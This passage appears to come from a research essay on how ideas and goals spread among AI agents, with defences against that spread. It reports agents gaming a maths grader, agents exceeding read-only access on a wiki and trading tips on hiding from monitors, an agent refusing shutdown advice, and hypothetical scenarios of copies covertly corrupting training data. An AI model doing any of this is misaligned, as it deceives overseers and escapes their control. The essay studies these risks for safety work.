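| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold |
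| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

None of the themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, but Li could classify the timing of only four of the first posters. If 15.3% of agents count as autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous agents about half the time.

The falls are also weak evidence that people had kept the themes going. The phrase "my human", which came from the site's own SKILL.md, fell more steeply than Crustafarianism did, and fads can fade when nobody is steering them. Li argues that the absurd style of the church's founding post suggests a human author, but language models can easily write in that style.

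The evidence of central control is stronger for a flood of comments. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Someone was probably running the accounts with a script, so Moltbook can have many similar comments even when few agents have taken up an idea.

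People could easily have written or prompted the famous posts. Li's evidence justifies doubt about any particular post, but it doesn't show that the viral stories as a whole were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

### Phrases and norms

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for ideas spreading on Moltbook during its first three weeks. They counted a phrase of two to five words as a cascade if at least two agents used it, and assumed that it spread from the earliest post. They found 10,323 cascades, and classified 97% as memes or other text, 317 as involving skills and six as involving behaviour.

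They also estimated how the chance of adopting a phrase depends on *x*, the number of exposures to it:

log-odds = −4.88 + 0.328*x* − 0.0074*x*².

This gives a probability of 0.8% with no exposures, 9% after ten and 22% after 20, where it levels off. A second analysis, of how soon agents adopted a phrase, seems to contradict this, since each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. One possible reason is that agents inclined to use a phrase do so early, which leaves mostly reluctant agents among those with many exposures.

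Neither analysis can separate copying from independent invention. Instances of one model often write the same short phrase without having read it anywhere, and the archive has no record of which posts each agent read. The small number of behavioural cascades is also uncertain, because Yee and Koh classified each cascade by the kind of submolt where it began, and they suspect their method misses changes in behaviour that don't involve repeating exact words.

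Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. Enforced norms look more like culture than a shared phrase does. However, a language model tends to match the text in its context, so an agent may follow a community's norms only while it is reading that community's posts. Researchers could test this by checking whether an agent still follows the norms on a different site after its context is wiped.

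### Chain letters on Moltbook

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for mind viruses. After removing a spam campaign about a cryptocurrency token, they had about 700,000 posts from before 18 March. They used keywords to narrow these to about 35,000, and a model classified about 2,000 of those, by some 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a mind virus. They then looked for later posts with the same links, wording or meaning.

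The clearest attempt was a chain letter that asked agents to post in a submolt called m/askmoltys, save that rule in their memory and copy the whole invitation at the end of every future post. It seemed to succeed at first, but most of the posts came from seven accounts that posted on similar schedules, probably because one person controlled them. A few other agents followed the instructions but stopped soon after the seven did, so the message seems to have reached some readers directly without spreading further from them.

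The researchers also tried to develop messages that would spread on Clawstagram, their local imitation of Moltbook and the network where an agent turned a welcome ritual into a reflection on consciousness. An agent first had to adopt the idea from a post and save it. After a wipe, it had to write a new post that could infect the next reader. No message led to a second infection, even when the message was harmless and the agents had empty persona files.

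The researchers had some success only when they let a program do part of the copying. They wrote posts to persuade agents to run an installation script that overwrote each agent's SOUL.md. These posts infected about 60% of agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, 5% on GPT-5.4 and none on Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested this for only one hop.

Clawstagram had few agents, and they had filled it with philosophical posts. These differences from the real site could have made infection harder or easier. A limited number of trials also can't rule out a low infection rate, which might be enough to sustain spread on a large forum. If 2,000 agents read a post and one in a thousand adopts its message and reposts it, the reproduction number is 2. But the researchers also found no sign of sustained spread on Moltbook, where some posts had a large audience.

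### Personas that people carry

Instances in separate chats can't read each other's words, but their users can pass text between them. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, described chatbot personas that spoke of awakening, spirals and their own survival. Some users posted prompts online, called "seeds", that were meant to bring out a similar persona in another person's chat. If someone pasted a seed into a new conversation, the persona could seem to have moved there.

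People do much of the selecting, because they choose which texts to save, post and try. The model may rebuild the persona more than copy it, since a short prompt can be enough to produce it if the model already associates that language with a certain character. Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed that these personas share themes with the viral persona in their experiments. A user who tries a seed is also likely to want such a persona and may encourage it without realising. To measure what the seed contributes, an experimenter could hold the same conversation with fresh instances, giving the seed to only half of them.

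It is also unclear how common these personas were, because public posts show that cases exist but not what share of conversations they make up. If a chatbot has 500 million users and one in 100,000 encounters such a persona, that is 5,000 people, enough to fill several busy forums even though such cases would be extremely rare. Public posts also leave out cases that users kept private, and some of the public cases may be role-play.

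### Towns in Minecraft

*Project Sid* (2024), a report from the AI company Altera, describes an earlier attempt to build societies of agents in the video game Minecraft, where they could talk, gather materials and make things. Each agent ran ten modules at once, for tasks such as remembering, setting goals and talking. A central controller made the main decisions and passed them to the other modules, so that what an agent said would match what it did. The largest simulations had from 500 to more than 1,000 agents, spread over several societies.

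The report gives an example of how a false belief can start in a simulated society. Someone asks an agent playing a villager what it is eating, and it answers "a bagel", although it has no food. That answer becomes part of its context, and it may then conclude that it doesn't need to look for food. If it tells others, they may act on the same mistake.

To study religion, Altera made 20 agents priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion whose deity is the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and had them try to convert a population of about 500. The researchers counted agents that mentioned the religion as converts, and agents that only used words such as "pasta" or "spaghetti" as indirect converts, and both numbers rose. Other topics became popular without anyone planting them, and these varied by town, with pranks catching on in one, for example, and environmental themes in another.

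The priests' missionary zeal came from their prompts, but the spread of the words beyond the priests is evidence of transmission. It is weak evidence of belief, because an agent can mention spaghetti while mocking the religion or talking about food. The agents' model had also been trained on text about Pastafarianism, so a single word from a priest could prompt another agent to produce the rest. The differences between towns are more interesting, since agents on the same model would probably have developed similar interests if they had never spoken to one another. Chance could have given each town a different topic, which conversation then reinforced.

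In later, much longer simulations, societies with identical roles and starting conditions ended in anything from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population. A single run is therefore weak evidence of which ideas or institutions such a society would usually develop.

### Agents on a German wiki

Agents can also build their own meeting places on sites meant for people. In late August 2026, researchers from a group called Nightingale searched the internet for unauthorised agent activity and found that agents had taken over DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers. Reuters first reported the finding. In *Import AI 472*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, Clark quotes Nightingale's count of 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Press reports mention more than 15,000 edits.

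The agents' task required them to look things up online. They were supposed to have read-only access to websites, but they found a way to write on the wiki with their reading tools. They used it to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. According to Fortune (2026), they also exchanged advice on hiding from human monitors.

According to Willison's timeline, the first agents posted collections of links on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. It stopped on 22 June, which the researchers say was the day after OpenAI found out, and resumed briefly at the start of July.

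The "ZZZ" names of the agents' backup pages look like an adaptation to the moderator's alphabetical deletions. An agent worked out this tactic after noticing the pattern, and posted a warning that told others where to find a backup. If agents had chosen names at random, deletion alone would also have made such names more common, but only after many other names had failed.

OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. If the two groups of agents exchanged no messages, they must have thought of a shared board independently, perhaps because OpenAI had trained them in similar ways. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who have since found more sites where agents gathered. These discoveries make it less likely that the wiki was an isolated case, but they can't be used to estimate how often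 agents try this, because the volunteers searched for successful cases and wouldn't have noticed agents that never left a message.

### Cheating among mathematics agents

Google DeepMind set 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work on 71 mathematics problems and instructed them not to cheat. Clark reports that the company gave them a public board, private messages and a library to communicate through. Whenever the automatic grader accepted an agent's proof, the software added the proof to the library for every agent to see.

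After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent discovered that it could fool the grader by changing what the notation in a problem meant. In the next 27 minutes, the agents used this trick to pass the remaining 34.

DeepMind sorted the 100 agents by how they responded:

| Response | Agents |
|---|---|
| Used the trick or otherwise ignored the ban | 9 |
| Hesitated, then used the trick | 5 |
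| Refused and objected | 24 |
| Never learned of the trick | 62 |

The trick most likely spread by copying. No agent had discovered it in the first 57 minutes, so it is very unlikely that several then invented it independently within half an hour. The software did some of the copying by putting every successful cheat in the library. The grader also created selection pressure for the trick, because it accepted false proofs as readily as genuine ones, and false ones took much less work.

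Agents that hesitated had two further reasons to give in. Some saw false proofs pass and concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff, the opposite of the mistake the OpenAI agents had made about their scorer in July. A solved problem also disappeared from the list, so a rival's quick cheat could waste the work an honest agent had already put into a proof. The rules of the experiment created this pressure, and agents might have resisted longer if each could still earn credit for a genuine proof.

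The agents all had the same weights, but of the 38 that knew about the trick, 14 exploited it or ignored the ban and 24 objected. These differences probably came from what each agent had seen and lost by then, and from chance. We can't tell from one run how often objectors would be in the majority.

One agent objected by refusing to prove anything more until the organisers restored fair conditions, and another denounced the cheating on the public board. Several, including some that had cheated, suggested technical fixes. But nobody was monitoring the complaints channel during the run, and the agents had no way to remove a false proof from the library. Although most of the agents that knew about the trick opposed it, every false proof that was accepted stayed in the library as an example for the rest.

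## Whether shared ideas can change what copies want

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on a false belief about how their test was scored. Most of them apparently still wanted to pass the test, as they had at the start. If someone had convinced them that nobody would check their transcripts, many would probably have lost interest in Hugging Face. An agent that had come to want the attack for its own sake would have carried on. Correcting a belief can therefore stop agents whose goals are unchanged, but it isn't enough if their goals have changed too.

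A group can also start to pursue something new even if its members' goals stay the same. *AGIs as collectives* points out that no single human was clever enough to take over from the chimpanzees, but millions of humans with an accumulating culture were. According to the essay, a group of AI systems would probably be less goal-directed than one equally capable system, because its members' goals may conflict. But competition between members could lead the whole group to behave dangerously, much as competition between companies has made humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. Such a group could redesign its own norms, which is far easier than redesigning a brain. Its developer might also struggle to retrain it, because it is hard to tell which members were responsible for what the group did.

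Memes that do badly among people may do well among AI agents. A promise that something will persist after the next context wipe, for example, means little to a person but may matter to an agent. While AI systems are few and deal mainly with people, they encounter mostly human ideas, and every test may suggest that their goals are sound. Once millions of agents talk to one another, the ideas that spread may be those that appeal to agents rather than to people.

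How much shared ideas matter depends on whether an agent's behaviour comes mainly from its training or from the ideas it has picked up since. On one view of human minds, a person's ideas predict their behaviour better than the built-in structure of their mind does. Training may matter more for AI agents. In the coding team of Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took up concern for AI welfare but not AI supremacy, so their training seems to have limited which ideas could influence them.

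### From one instance to the rest

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes how a bad goal could spread among AI systems that mostly started with good ones. In its main example, an AI sometimes dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it only replaces some filler text with something more pleasant, but occasionally it leaves a note in long-term memory to make later instances care more about AI welfare. Instances might eventually care enough to try to take power over the company, perhaps by secretly corrupting future models' training data. The essay acknowledges that the AI's motives might be justifiable.

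Long-term memory here means anything that lets instances write information and read it later, across many tasks. It could be a store of text, a shared codebase or regular retraining on recent work.

The process starts when the goal arises in at least one instance, and even a rare goal has many chances to arise in a large deployment. Suppose it arises in one session in a million. A developer that tests the model in 10,000 sessions before release has about a 1% chance of seeing the goal. Over ten million sessions after release, the goal will arise about ten times.

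In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic accepts that training may leave some misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions) in particular contexts. It sees no reason to expect this behaviour to be strategic, covert or consistent across contexts. It worries mainly that a rare lapse could coincide with a good opportunity to do harm. Redwood Research argues that memory could make an inconsistent goal consistent.

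Shared ideas can change what copies want only if a stored note changes what later instances do. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that even irrelevant memories can do this. They gave agents memories that reflected traits such as impatience, cost-consciousness or risk tolerance, then set them tasks where those traits shouldn't have mattered. For example, an agent that remembered someone liked cheap flights might choose the cheapest backup service for a hospital's records. Across eight models, these memories made the agents' choices of software settings worse in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

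The researchers refined their 105 scenarios over several rounds to expose the problem, so the rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. The agents may also have been misapplying someone else's preferences rather than acquiring their own, though a note can change what an agent does without changing what it wants.

Repeated editing could strengthen a stored preference. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a mild preference that intensifies each time an agent summarises its memory, until the agent acts against what the user wanted. The example is plausible but does not come from an experiment. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, confident texts became more moderate, so retelling can also weaken a preference.

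The mind-virus experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that ideas from other agents can redirect an agent. Coding agents that adopted a love of whales planned to contact whale researchers, although they had no email. Agents that adopted AI supremacy also abandoned their assigned work, and one declared a teammate a "Hostile Artifact" and called on others to purge it. In the virus chain, the researchers asked an agent that had adopted the AI welfare message for advice on shutting down a fleet of old AI agents. It replied, "I'm not the right mind to advise you on this."

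That refusal is more impressive than a repeated slogan because the agent applied the idea to a new request. But the agent said it had just read files about minds that treated each other as having worth, and without those files a fresh instance would presumably have helped. The agents' commitment also had limits in practice. An agent sent a command to the cloud service that hosted it in only one of 20 trials on AI supremacy, while agents often plotted against other agents.

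Redwood Research's argument depends most on the claim that long-term goals give agents a reason to spread them. An agent with a long-term goal can gain a great deal by influencing later instances, since they could continue its work, while an agent that wants only to finish its current task gains nothing. The share of notes in memory that are about long-term goals should therefore be larger than the share of instances that have such goals.

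The experiments only partially support this claim, because the researchers deliberately developed messages that would spread and didn't test how often an agent with an ordinary long-term goal starts recruiting on its own. Along many chains, the ideology also faded while agents kept inviting one another to join, so selection preserved the invitation better than the goal.

A copy that reads a note also lacks the circumstances that led the writer to the goal. It has the same weights, but it is in an ordinary context, where by assumption copies rarely have that goal. A few lines of text would have to produce the goal that an unusual situation produced in the writer. If the writer is trying to hide the goal from human monitors, it can't make those lines very explicit.

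Even a note that persuades few readers may spread a goal if many instances read it, as with a post on a large forum. Suppose one reader in 1,000 adopts the goal, and one in ten of those writes another note. The goal dies out if 5,000 instances read each note, but it can keep spreading if 15,000 do. A test with a few hundred instances would probably not distinguish the two cases. This supports Redwood Research's point that auditors can't easily reproduce the history that builds up in a real deployment.

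Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* gives a real example of a trait that spread during use. For a time, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The essay treats this as instances influencing each other through the internet, but instances with the same instructions could also have adopted the name independently. Even if the name did spread between instances, that would not show that a long-term plan can.

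The same essay describes a way to influence other copies without persuading them. An instance with a long-term goal could start unauthorised copies of itself on the company's computers, then alter other instances' memory files, system prompts or internal activity. This would take considerable hacking skill, but far less cooperation from the other copies.

Redwood Research considers the spread of a goal during use the most plausible near-term way for an AI to become consistently hostile to its developers, though still quite unlikely with the models it discusses. The AI might not have the goal yet when it is tested before release, so it wouldn't have to deceive anyone in those tests. Redwood Research largely agrees with Anthropic that Mythos Preview is too poor at secret long-term planning to spread a goal this way without someone noticing quickly, but expects that obstacle to disappear soon.

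The July attack by OpenAI's agents makes some of this easier to believe. Hundreds of instances joined unauthorised work after exchanging messages, and some recruited others. But most instances were still trying to do well on their assigned test, so the attack is much better evidence for shared methods than for a shared new goal.

### Selection during use and during training

One objection to Redwood Research's argument is that training selects much more strongly than ordinary use. During training, software scores huge numbers of attempts and adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. During use, the weights usually stay fixed, and selection acts only on notes and files. If training makes it very hard to find text that would turn the model against its developers, agents are unlikely to come across such text by accident.

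In the virus chain, a search for a message that would spread among Sonnet 4.6 agents failed, which supports this objection. AI supremacy did spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents, which counts against it, at least for less resistant models. Both results came from deliberate searches, which would usually cover more possibilities than natural variation in agents' notes.

Another part of the objection is that training and use probably favour similar goals. If a model easily develops secret ambitions, some should have appeared in training, so their absence there is reassuring to the extent that training resembles use.

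Suppose one model in five is prone to secret ambitions, and training would reveal them in three-quarters of the prone models and in none of the models that aren't prone. If no such ambitions appear in training, the chance that a model is prone falls from 20% to about 6%. If training would reveal them in only a quarter of the prone models, the chance falls only to about 16%. Finding none is also weaker evidence if developers tried hard to suppress such ambitions in training but do nothing about them during use.

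This reasoning suggests that agents will mostly spread the faults that developers already see in training, such as careless work and cheating. The cases so far fit this. Google DeepMind's mathematics agents spread a trick for fooling a grader, and OpenAI's agents spread a way to fake their transcripts.

Supporters of the argument can point out that thinking about the distant future is more natural for an AI in use than for one in training. A training attempt ends and its results usually disappear, while an AI in use may work on a project that continues for months, and later instances will inherit what it does.

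If the developer also retrains the AI as it works, even a well-intentioned AI could have a reason to resist the retraining. Suppose it is doing honest research, but the scoring favours versions that cheat. It might pretend to go along with the scoring so that retraining wouldn't replace its goals and ruin the project.

It is less clear that such patience would win. If developers judge notes by the results of six-month projects, selection happens only twice a year. Notes that spread within an hour could go through thousands of rounds of selection in a year, and would tend to crowd out slower ones. A patient goal might still survive if the agents that hold it deliberately protect it, since they wouldn't need many rounds of trial and error to find a good strategy.

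For AI systems with fixed weights and text memories, the objection seems stronger to me than the argument for widespread secret ambitions. The objection would be weaker for systems that keep learning during use, because their dispositions could change along with their weights after developers tested them.

Selection can also favour the wrong goals even when developers are trying to remove them. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) models beliefs that each have a score on an alignment test and a true value, which is the effect the belief would actually have. In this model, repeated testing can lead a whole population to adopt deceptive beliefs, which score well but do harm.

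A small difference in pass rates is enough for deceptive beliefs to take over. Suppose honest beliefs pass a test 90% of the time and deceptive ones 99%, and copies of the beliefs that pass replace those that fail. Deceptive beliefs then have the same 10% advantage per round as the more infectious idea in the earlier example, and they spread just as quickly. A reviewer who deletes suspicious notes from a shared memory could have the same effect, by leaving behind the harmful notes that look innocent.

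### Copies of one person

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) notes that people's goals can change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. An emulated person need never go hungry, but would still have friends and colleagues and hear new arguments, so copies could develop different goals as well as different memories. Copies could also conflict even if their goals didn't change, because each might care most about its own happiness.

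Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of copies with stable, shared aims. He calls these groups superorganisms. Their members are related emulations, each willing to sacrifice itself for those aims.

Part of the advantage comes from saving an emulated worker when she is rested and alert, starting a copy for each short task, and deleting it afterwards. Shulman thinks this could increase productivity severalfold. It would also keep the copies' motives stable, because a group could test the saved version thoroughly and replace each working copy before experience could change its values much. A government could repeat this to staff an army or a police force with millions of copies that all had the loyalties of one tested original.

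Most people would object to deletion after an hour's work, but Shulman thinks enough would accept it. Some philosophers believe that psychological continuity matters more than the survival of a particular body or copy. Someone with that view might think being deleted and replaced with last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

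Copies could also change one another's values on purpose. A woman who cares only about her own future copies might make two and care about them equally. Her wishes are more likely to come true if the two also care equally about each other, so she has a reason to teach them to. A fairly selfish original could therefore create a loyal group.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that a mind's values are like a small file that someone can hold constant while the rest of the mind learns. He argues that as copies adapt to different work, their values may change along with their skills, and that detecting every change could be expensive. He adds that starting all workers from one saved version avoids this but wastes what they learn, since there may be no way to merge the skills of a thousand specialists into one mind.

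Hanson also thinks shared values are less necessary for cooperation than Shulman suggests. Property, contracts and trade already allow people with different aims to work together, and an emulated person could agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy. Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would find cooperation somewhat easier, but he sees no reason why this should produce a single group covering a whole civilisation.

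*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a society between these extremes. All the copies of one original form a clan, and its members trust each other more than people today trust their families or identical twins. Clans preserve unity by preventing their members from competing or arguing with one another. Short-lived copies called spurs do most of the work. They begin with the working day and end or retire by its close. A spur has little time to acquire new goals, but it also misses the chance to learn from its work.

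Hanson expects culture to vary within a clan. Because members can take their clan for granted, they identify more with their job and team, and newly copied teams quickly develop distinct cultures. Two teams made from the same people could therefore differ in what they admire and how they behave. Older minds would probably be less open to such changes, since Hanson expects long experience to make minds inflexible.

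The goals of the whole population could change even if every clan kept its own. Hanson predicts that the 1,000 most productive clans would earn most of the wages, so traits that help people work would become common. For instance, he expects emulated people to be more religious and more likely to marry, because he thinks such people are more productive. He also expects poverty and competition to move society back towards the values of farming cultures.

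Shulman sees a more serious danger in this competition. A group might gain from an alteration that makes its members more productive but risks changing their values. If rivals adopt it, the group may have to follow or go bankrupt. Each step could look necessary, yet the resulting society could contain nothing its founders cared about. Shulman suggests that emulated people might try to prevent this by forming a single authority strong enough to limit competition. Such an authority could equally well protect a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

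### What a reset removes

Forethought argues that institutions run by advanced AI could preserve a goal for millions of years, provided that someone first learns how to give AI systems the intended goals. Part of the argument is that redundancy can protect stored information from damage. If an institution keeps three copies of each bit in different places, and each copy has an independent one in 1,000 chance of damage, a majority vote among the three gives the wrong bit only about three times in a million. Better error-correcting codes achieve even lower error rates with less storage.

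This method protects the text of a goal, but not its interpretation. As Forethought acknowledges, a computer can process every digit correctly and still reach a new conclusion from new information. The concepts in a goal may also stop fitting the world. An institution might have instructions to preserve democracy that were written when each person had one body. If people later learned to copy themselves, it would have to decide whether a thousand copies of one citizen should have a thousand votes.

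Forethought's main answer is to restart minds from a trusted earlier state. How much this helps depends on where the new goal is stored.

| Reset | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Clear an AI agent's context | The conversation and the agent's conclusions from it | Its files and weights |
| Restore its original files too | Its notes and changes to its persona | Its weights, other agents' files and public posts |
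| Restore its original weights too | Habits from later training | The original model's weaknesses, other agents' files and public posts |
| Restart an emulated person from a scan | Memories and changes of mind since the scan | The person's character and the surrounding culture |

Resets work best against slow persuasion. If a culture has a 1% chance each day of converting an emulated person to some cause, someone who lives in it for a year has a 97% chance of converting. If a fresh copy takes over every morning, only about 1% of the copies are converts on any given evening. But if one afternoon's conversation converts half of the copies, half are still converts that evening despite the daily resets.

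The new copy also starts out among the same books, colleagues and customs that persuaded the old one. Where short-lived copies do most of the work, the culture could survive in their reports and in the few people who live long enough to remember it. OpenAI's agents had no messages from their earlier board when they built the July one, but training had probably made them more inclined to look for each other.

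Resets would raise serious ethical problems if an institution imposed them on emulated people, and perhaps also if it imposed them on AI systems. Forethought discusses them anyway, because these problems might not deter an unscrupulous group.

An institution could also ask a fresh copy of the original to judge whether its successors have changed. This can work even if the fresh copy has the same weaknesses as they do, but the result depends on what it hears. Suppose a persuasive argument has convinced a group of copies that they should deceive their owners. A fresh copy that hears only the conclusion will probably object, but one that hears the whole argument may be convinced too.

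Withholding the argument from the original mind makes the check more reliable at detecting change, but worse at telling a mistake from a discovery. An original that predates a moral advance might object to the conclusion at first but agree after hearing the reasons.

Always comparing with the original also matters, because if each generation checks only the next, a goal can move a long way in steps too small to alarm anyone.

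Forethought proposes giving several fresh copies the same evidence in different orders. If their conclusions differ, the order has influenced them when it shouldn't have. A majority vote can also remove random changes. Neither method helps if an argument misleads this kind of mind whatever order the evidence comes in, because all the copies will reach the same wrong conclusion.

Copies that test a suspect copy may have to read the same material that changed it, and Forethought warns that this could change the testers' values too. It suggests that a few unaffected testers could raise the alarm and have everyone else reset. But if the copies are very similar, the material may affect every tester.

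Shulman proposes an arrangement for enforcing treaties that would also avoid some of this problem. Rival superorganisms would form joint inspection teams with copies from each group, and any member could warn the outside world. An argument that persuaded one lineage might then fail with another, although this protection would be weaker if the lineages came from similar people.

The OpenAI agents came mostly from one set of weights, yet they produced many competing theories and techniques within a week. Copying the weights perfectly didn't stop the agents from changing the messages. Forethought therefore seems too optimistic about ideas when it expects that AI systems copied without errors will vary little, and that self-replicating faults will rarely arise as a result.

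Forethought is less confident that an institution could keep its goals stable than that it could preserve information, but still thinks it more likely than not that the institution could eliminate nearly all unwanted change in its goals. As a last resort, the institution could refuse to consider troubling arguments, or even stop all progress in philosophy. It would then also keep any mistaken goals it started with.

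### Listening to dangerous ideas

*Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, a memo from 2024, is about how a civilisation could keep reflecting on its values without falling for a harmful idea. People need to consider many value systems, or they may settle too early on a poor one. But some value systems could be traps, which the memo defines as both viral and bad. A value system is viral for someone if merely considering it gives them more than a 50% chance of adopting it permanently, and bad if it is at most 1% as good as what they would have chosen after perfect reflection.

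A value system could lock people in with a rule against considering any other. People today seldom obey their values that strictly, but the memo warns that advanced technology for controlling minds could make such a rule effective. Advanced AI could also search for viral ideas by testing them on simulated people. According to the memo, good ideas will probably be somewhat more viral than bad ones on average, but not by enough to make the most viral ideas safe.

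Exploring value systems conflicts with avoiding traps. Suppose 1% of value systems are good, another 1% are traps, and someone considers them in random order. They are equally likely to reach a trap or a good system first. If traps are ten times rarer, the chance of reaching a trap first is still about 9%. To do better, they need some way to recognise a trap before considering it.

The memo suggests examining how an idea persuades a simulated person, to see whether it does so through sound argument or by exploiting a flaw. One commenter doubts that anyone could list all the valid ways to change one's values. Another proposes checking whether the person could still change their mind afterwards. A third would listen only to value systems that endorse further listening, but admits that subtler traps could pass this test.

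Copies could try out an idea on one another's behalf. Hanson imagines that emulated people will use a sealed "safe" to share a judgement without revealing the secret behind it. Two copies go in, one explains the secret to the other, and only a yes or no comes out, which tells the people outside whether they would have agreed. Someone could use the same device to learn whether a new value system would convince them, without hearing it themselves.

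The answer would be yes for both a trap and a good argument. A better question for a copy that has accepted the idea might be whether it still wants to hear objections. But a trapped copy might see that honestly answering no would stop the idea from spreading, and say yes instead.

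## What slows or stops the spread of a harmful idea

A harmful idea can only spread if carriers meet other agents, persuade some of them, and stay infected long enough to do so. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, put these factors into one formula. For a population of similar agents, the reproduction number is

*R* = *λp*/*γ*,

where *λ* is the rate at which a carrier contacts new agents, *p* is the infection rate, and *γ* is the rate at which carriers recover or someone isolates them. Restricting contact lowers *λ*, warnings lower *p*, and resets raise *γ*.

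A developer can also try to prevent harmful ideas from arising, but the few that still arise may spread widely. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, agents took a harmful action in 0–5% of ordinary tasks. When they continued from a work history in which another model had already chosen that action, they carried it out in 40–95% of cases. This was 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when someone asked them directly. The researchers presented the history as the agent's own earlier work, so a message from a stranger might have less influence.

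### A short warning

In the virus chain, Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the new agents' persona files that described mind viruses and told agents not to comply with requests to do something and pass it on. Before the warning was added, the infection rate from carriers with the idea in their persona file was at least 55%. The warning stopped the spread completely. Some warned agents persuaded the carrier to remove the idea from its persona file, so the warning can raise *γ* as well as lower *p*.

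The researchers then searched for messages that could spread despite the warning. Over 15 generations, they tried more than 150 on Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, and none spread beyond one hop. The most successful was a version of the cryptocurrency advertisement that presented copying as a practical tip for dealing with context wipes. It infected about 5% of the agents that the first carrier met. In a few other cases, an agent did what the message asked but refused to pass it on. A warned population could therefore stop an outbreak and still lose some files if the message asked agents to delete them.

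The search is weaker evidence that no message could spread despite the warning. Kimi K2.5 wrote the messages, and it nearly always included an open request to pass them on, which is what the warning describes. Kimi had also failed to find a file-deletion message that spread among unwarned Haiku 4.5 agents, but a later search with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, found one. A better writer might similarly find a message that spreads among warned agents. The warning also doesn't help agents recognise a habit that spreads without any request, as the goblins did.

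An operator may not need to warn every agent. If *R* would otherwise be 2.75, as in the earlier example with five contacts per carrier, warning a share *v* of the population reduces it to 2.75(1 − *v*), which falls below 1 once 64% of agents have been warned. This assumes that the warning always works and that carriers meet agents at random. A cluster of unwarned agents could still keep the idea spreading.

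### The cost of suspicion

Useful advice can look like a mind virus. The message "Run the tests for the file you are changing, and tell the next agent to do the same" contains an instruction and a request to pass it on, so an agent that took a warning about mind viruses literally would reject it.

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured a drawback of this kind in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. Seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory, and the researchers sent one of them a malicious instruction meant to cause an explosion. They compared two defences, a general safety instruction and a "vaccine", their term for a false memory of having refused a malicious request on an unrelated subject. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also works to stop the spread.

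The researchers tested five OpenAI models, with 36 runs per model for each defence. In a separate test, they measured how often agents accepted odd but harmless requests.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
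| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

On average, the instructions made agents much less cooperative, but the vaccines didn't. One possible reason is that the memory used as a vaccine gives the agent an example of what to refuse, while a general instruction leaves it to guess how suspicious to be.

The averages combine very different results from different models. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the passive and active vaccine instructions each prevented every explosion, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% with the passive one and to 17% with the active one. With GPT-3.5, the instructions made explosions more common. GPT-4o mini avoided an explosion in half of its runs with or without the passive vaccine, while the active vaccine raised that share to 86%.

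These models are now old, and how often agents accept odd requests is only a rough measure of how well they work together. To find out whether the mind-virus warning also makes agents reject useful ideas, researchers could give current agents useful rules that include a request to be passed on, and count how many persist with and without the warning.

### Work, persona and trust

The distraction that protected busy agents in the virus chain may not last. One agent carrying a cryptocurrency advertisement decided to keep it, then noticed an unfinished book-tracking program and asked the next agent about that instead. The agent still had the advertisement in its files, so the advertisement could spread again once the work was finished.

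Agents with an empty persona file were more vulnerable, while even OpenClaw's default file seems to offer some protection. When Papadopoulos and colleagues moved the mind viruses from their coding team to the virus chain, the AI supremacy and German dominance viruses failed to infect even the first new agent. The researchers attribute this largely to the default file.

Agents were also suspicious of contacts made through a social network, which lowered the infection rate substantially. One agent objected that it couldn't verify the sender and that passing the message on would multiply any harm. It offered to review the installation command separately, a sensible way to keep useful content while refusing to spread the message. Such suspicion gives less protection against messages between colleagues, because agents have good reason to trust that channel until a colleague becomes a carrier.

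### Restricting contact

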